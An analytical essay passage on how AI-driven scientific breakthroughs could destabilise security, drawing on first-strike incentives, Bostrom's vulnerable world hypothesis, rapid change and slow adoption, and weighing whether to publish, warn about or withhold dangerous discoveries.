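Some discoveries could be more dangerous in the hands of one government than in those of many criminals. Mitre (2025) made this argument to a US Senate subcommittee in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, drawing on a paper he wrote with Joel Predd, a colleague at the research organisation RAND. He warned that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with at least human-level ability across a wide range of mental tasks, might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon". His example is a system so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in an enemy's networks that its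 first strike would leave the enemy unable to retaliate in kind.

Fear of an AI weapon could cause a war even if the weapon doesn't exist. Suppose a government believes, rightly or wrongly, that there is a 20% chance a rival will soon be able to disable its defences. If it rates that loss at 100, its expected loss is 20. Sabotaging the rival's data centres now looks like the better choice if the government rates the expected harm to itself, including from retaliation, at 15. Mitre argues that perceptions of a first-mover advantage could matter as much as the technology, and that mistaken perceptions could lead to pre-emptive attacks.

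RAND has run exercises in which participants advise the US government during an imagined AI crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes one in which participants who believed in a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response. This suggests that real leaders' beliefs about the technology would affect their decision, though an exercise can't show what they would do. The encryption rumours of November 2026 also showed how quickly people can become alarmed about a result they haven't seen.

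A discovery that made missile submarines easy to track could bring back a Cold War incentive to strike first. Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, recounts that American war plans leaned much more towards striking first until the mid-1960s, when both superpowers had forces that could survive an attack and retaliate. Submarines were especially useful for this because an enemy could not find them all. A sufficiently capable AI might find a way to track them from ocean measurements that navies already collect, without a new kind of sensor.

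But a weapon has to be almost perfect to be decisive. If a country has ten missile submarines and an attacker has a 95% chance of disabling each, independently of the others, the chance of disabling all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60%. Few leaders would accept a 40% risk of nuclear retaliation, and they couldn't rehearse the attack to improve their odds. *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026) finds that publicly known cyber operations have largely fallen short of strategic expectations, though Sulmeyer expects AI to ease their main constraint, a shortage of human experts.

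An advantage may also be short-lived. The American monopoly on atomic bombs lasted only four years. Mitre himself says that, in the history of military innovation, being able to adopt a technology has mattered more than achieving the breakthrough first.

These are good reasons to doubt that a breakthrough would let one country dominate the rest, but a frightened rival may not believe them and might attack anyway. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, instead of relying on winning an all-out race. This seems sensible, since a country that expects to survive a surprise has less reason to attack first.

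In theory, increasing an already moderate advantage for attackers can leave states better off, contrary to the usual view. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defence has a large advantage. They do worst when attackers have a moderate advantage, because they pay for large armies and still fight large wars. When attackers have a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be smaller, quicker and less destructive. This last finding is hard to apply to nuclear weapons or engineered viruses, which could do enormous damage in a very short war.

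Controlling access to AI can also bring advantages. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the company had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off worldwide. This cut off firms and public bodies in allied countries without notice. A country that relies on such a model to find flaws in its hospitals' software could lose that protection when it is most needed. Few countries can build a substitute, because two countries control about 90% of the computing power used for the most advanced systems.

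### The means of mass harm in many hands

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom illustrates this with an alternative history in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Governments might ban physics research, but students would try to guess the reason for the ban and some would succeed. Governments might also confiscate glass and batteries, but people would hide some. Bostrom expects that many cities would be destroyed, and he calls this the optimistic version. In reality a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, but nobody knew a bomb would be so hard to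 build before doing the physics.

His "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it is governed. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output lasting over a decade. He thinks the danger comes from combining such technology with three features of today's world: states can't reliably stop individuals from preparing an attack, countries can't reliably solve shared problems, and people's motives vary widely, with a few people willing to destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly themselves.

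Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability.

| Type | What goes wrong | His example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs from household materials |
| 2a | Powerful actors have an incentive to cause mass destruction | A nuclear first strike that prevents retaliation |
| 2b | Very many people have an incentive to do slight damage | Much worse global warming |
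| 0 | A technology has a hidden risk that causes disaster by accident | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

Household bombs would be so dangerous because even a very rare motive is shared by many people in a large enough population. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction and could not be deterred. Among 8 billion people, that is more than 8,000. If only 30,000 specialists could use the technology, the expected number at one in a million would be 0.03. A discovery that takes rare skills to use may therefore be fairly safe until a person or an AI system makes it easy to use.

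The damage each attack does matters as much as how easy it is to carry out. Bostrom imagines a small nuclear device that takes five semi-skilled people a year to build, and doubts that this would devastate civilisation. If the same effort let them release a virus that killed billions, he thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years.

Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people with violent motives would reduce this kind of risk by only 5 or 10%, because nobody knows whether devastation would take one attacker or ten thousand. If every power of ten in that range is equally likely, halving the number of attackers prevents disaster only when the number required is larger than the new total but no larger than the old one. A factor of two covers about 0.3 of a power of ten, and the range spans four powers, so the reduction is 0.3/4, or about 7.5%.

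A breakthrough could also cause harm that nobody intended. In 1954 American scientists predicted that a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo would yield about 6 megatons, and no more than 8. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not add to the yield. The fallout poisoned people on islands downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. An AI system could make a similar mistake in an analysis too long for anyone to check.

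Knowledge has seldom been the only obstacle to causing mass destruction, which is the best reason to doubt that discoveries will put it within many people's reach. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, sought both nuclear and biological weapons. Its 1995 nerve agent attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people and injured thousands, far below the scale Bostrom has in mind. He considers it an open question whether his hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The record so far is somewhat reassuring, but it comes from a time when few people could make discoveries of this kind.

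Bostrom's general remedy is at least as controversial as the hypothesis. He describes a system in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and AI alerts officials to suspicious activity. At $140 a person each year, it would cost less than 1% of global output. He does not discuss the drawbacks in detail. The obvious one is that a government with such a system could crush any opposition, and could then cause a different kind of disaster and perhaps make it permanent.

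More limited measures would still help with particular dangers. Bostrom suggests checking the backgrounds of staff in some biological laboratories, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that individuals don't own the machines that make it. In *Infinite Potential*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) draw on another of RAND's exercises to propose better biological surveillance and early warning. Monitoring for outbreaks could detect a virus that nobody had predicted.

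### Too many changes at once

A run of discoveries could overwhelm governments even if they could manage each one alone. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a decade. At ten times the normal pace, the almost twelve years between Rutherford's "moonshine" speech and the first atomic bomb would shrink to about 14 months.

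MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this to produce "grand challenges", developments that force important and hard-to-reverse decisions in rapid succession. Their examples include new weapons of mass destruction, governments that use AI to entrench their rule, and digital beings that might deserve moral consideration. Forethought, the research organisation that published the paper, estimates that the mental work AI systems can do is growing more than twentyfold a year. Unlike some forecasts, MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument doesn't depend on AI improving itself. They think that once AI can meaningfully substitute for human researchers, a century's progress in a decade would be likely even if computing power stopped growing and algorithms improved more slowly.

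A simple queueing model shows why institutions might fail suddenly. Suppose major problems reach a government at random times, averaging one a year, and it has the capacity to solve an average of 1.5 a year. If the work each problem takes also varies randomly, the standard formula gives an average time from arrival to solution of 1/(1.5 − 1), or two years. If 1.4 problems arrive each year, the average rises to 1/(1.5 − 1.4), or ten years. Above 1.5, the backlog grows without limit. A government that seems to be coping may therefore be close to a point where a small increase in arrivals would leave problems unsolved for years.

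Some planning is already too slow to keep up with changes in cyber risk. The Five Eyes agencies warned in June 2026 that assumptions about this risk can go out of date in months, according to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026). Planners will have to revise such assumptions many times during an eight-year programme to replace encryption.

However, a discovery doesn't force anyone to act until it affects something people do. AI systems produced hundreds of mathematical results in the autumn of 2026, which overwhelmed mathematicians but left daily life much as before. Governments could also use AI to draft rules or analyse risks faster, and so handle more problems. That would help less with decisions that need a vote, a court case or an agreement between rival countries, where disagreement causes the delay.

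### How much time slow adoption gives

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the most developed case against sudden disruption. It distinguishes between inventing an AI method, building useful products with it, and spreading those products through the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the spread to take decades, because people have to change their habits, organisations their ways of working, and governments their laws. Factories took decades to gain much from electricity because their owners had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work. In fields where mistakes can kill, such as medicine, regulation and caution slow adoption further.

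Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is a good answer to the fear of too many changes at once. If an AI system designed a hundred promising medicines in a week, each would still need clinical trials, which would give regulators years to prepare. The argument also partly answers the fear of a decisive advantage, because an army has to build, test and learn to use a new weapon. Mitre's point about adoption supports them on this second point.

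Slow adoption is a weaker safeguard against harm by individuals. It gives some protection against a new virus, which somebody has to make in a laboratory, but none against a weapon made from household materials. It also doesn't stop a rival from striking first out of fear, which spreads much faster than technology.

Slow adoption can make matters worse when an attack needs only software. A hospital needs regulatory approval, staff training and the agreement of its customers before it can replace an old system, while a criminal gang needs only one working copy of an attack. The delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe therefore fall mostly on the defender. Mosca's y, the time it takes to replace encryption, measures one such delay.

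Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly reply that attackers have been slow to change too. Woodward and Rogoyski noted in August 2026 that the AI-run campaigns seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses, such as default passwords and missing updates, and had not yet gained access where basic security was sound. The Zero Energy test doesn't refute this, because the models started inside the network. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm whatever its source, which would help even if they are wrong about the pace of change. For example, a hospital with paper procedures and separate backups can keep treating patients after an unforeseen attack.

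### Publishing, warning and withholding

In Bostrom's alternative history, Szilard discovers the household bomb and wants his colleagues to stop publishing their work. Few of them will listen unless he explains why, but explaining would spread the secret. Someone whose AI system has just produced a dangerous and unexpected result faces much the same problem. They can publish the result, warn defenders before publishing, or withhold it.

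Publishing a breakthrough lets everyone prepare at the same time, including small organisations that nobody would think to warn, and lets outside experts find mistakes. But it does harm when attackers can use the information before defenders can. Publishing a weakness in HAWK did no harm because nobody depended on the scheme. Publishing a practical method of breaking RSA would do harm, because banks and websites would need years to replace it everywhere.

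Security researchers usually warn defenders before publishing a flaw. Google's Project Zero, which looks for unknown flaws, normally gives a software maker 90 days to produce a repair before it publishes the details. This works well when one company can fix the problem but badly when thousands must act, because a secret is more likely to leak when more people know it. The finder also has to decide whom to tell, and large companies and friendly governments are likely to hear first. Partial secrecy can also cause panic, as it did before Anthropic's lattice papers.

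Withholding a breakthrough delays its effects, but other people may make the same discovery. If somebody else would find it after two years on average, with the same chance each month until someone does, the probability that nobody has found it after t years is e^(−t/2).

| Time needed for protection | Chance that nobody else finds it first |
|---|---|
| 90 days | 88% |
| 1 year | 61% |
| 8 years | 2% |

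Keeping a flaw secret briefly while a program is repaired is therefore a reasonable risk, but trying to keep broken encryption secret for eight years would almost certainly fail. With AI, the average time to rediscovery could be well under two years. If a leading company's model made the discovery, rivals' models may soon be able to repeat it. AISI found that open-weight models were only 4 to 7 months behind in hacking.

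Researchers can also give away a secret when they stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin, urging him to build one too. If an AI company suddenly stopped publishing on some branch of mathematics, rivals could infer where to look.

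Someone who breaks an encryption scheme may do best to announce the danger without revealing the method. For example, cryptographers have published large numbers as factoring challenges. Someone with a fast factoring method could prove it works by publishing the two prime factors of one of these numbers, while keeping the method secret. But this would also show everyone else that a method exists. The work on AES suggests that this knowledge alone can help others find one, because Mythos Preview made no serious attempt until a researcher told it not to assume that the problem was impossible.

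Withholding makes most sense for something like the design of a dangerous virus with no existing protection. Publishing the design would immediately help attackers but hardly help most defenders. Bostrom calls censorship a stopgap at best, but he also argues that the order in which technologies arrive is important, and that people should delay dangerous ones and speed up protective ones. A company could share the design with the few laboratories able to develop a vaccine, though one of them might leak it.

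All these choices depend on somebody recognising that a result is dangerous. Swanson's two sets of papers on blood and fish oil had been in print for years before anyone saw that they were connected. When OpenAI published its 722 manuscripts in October 2026, people had understood almost none of them, so nobody outside the company could tell whether one contained the missing half of an attack.
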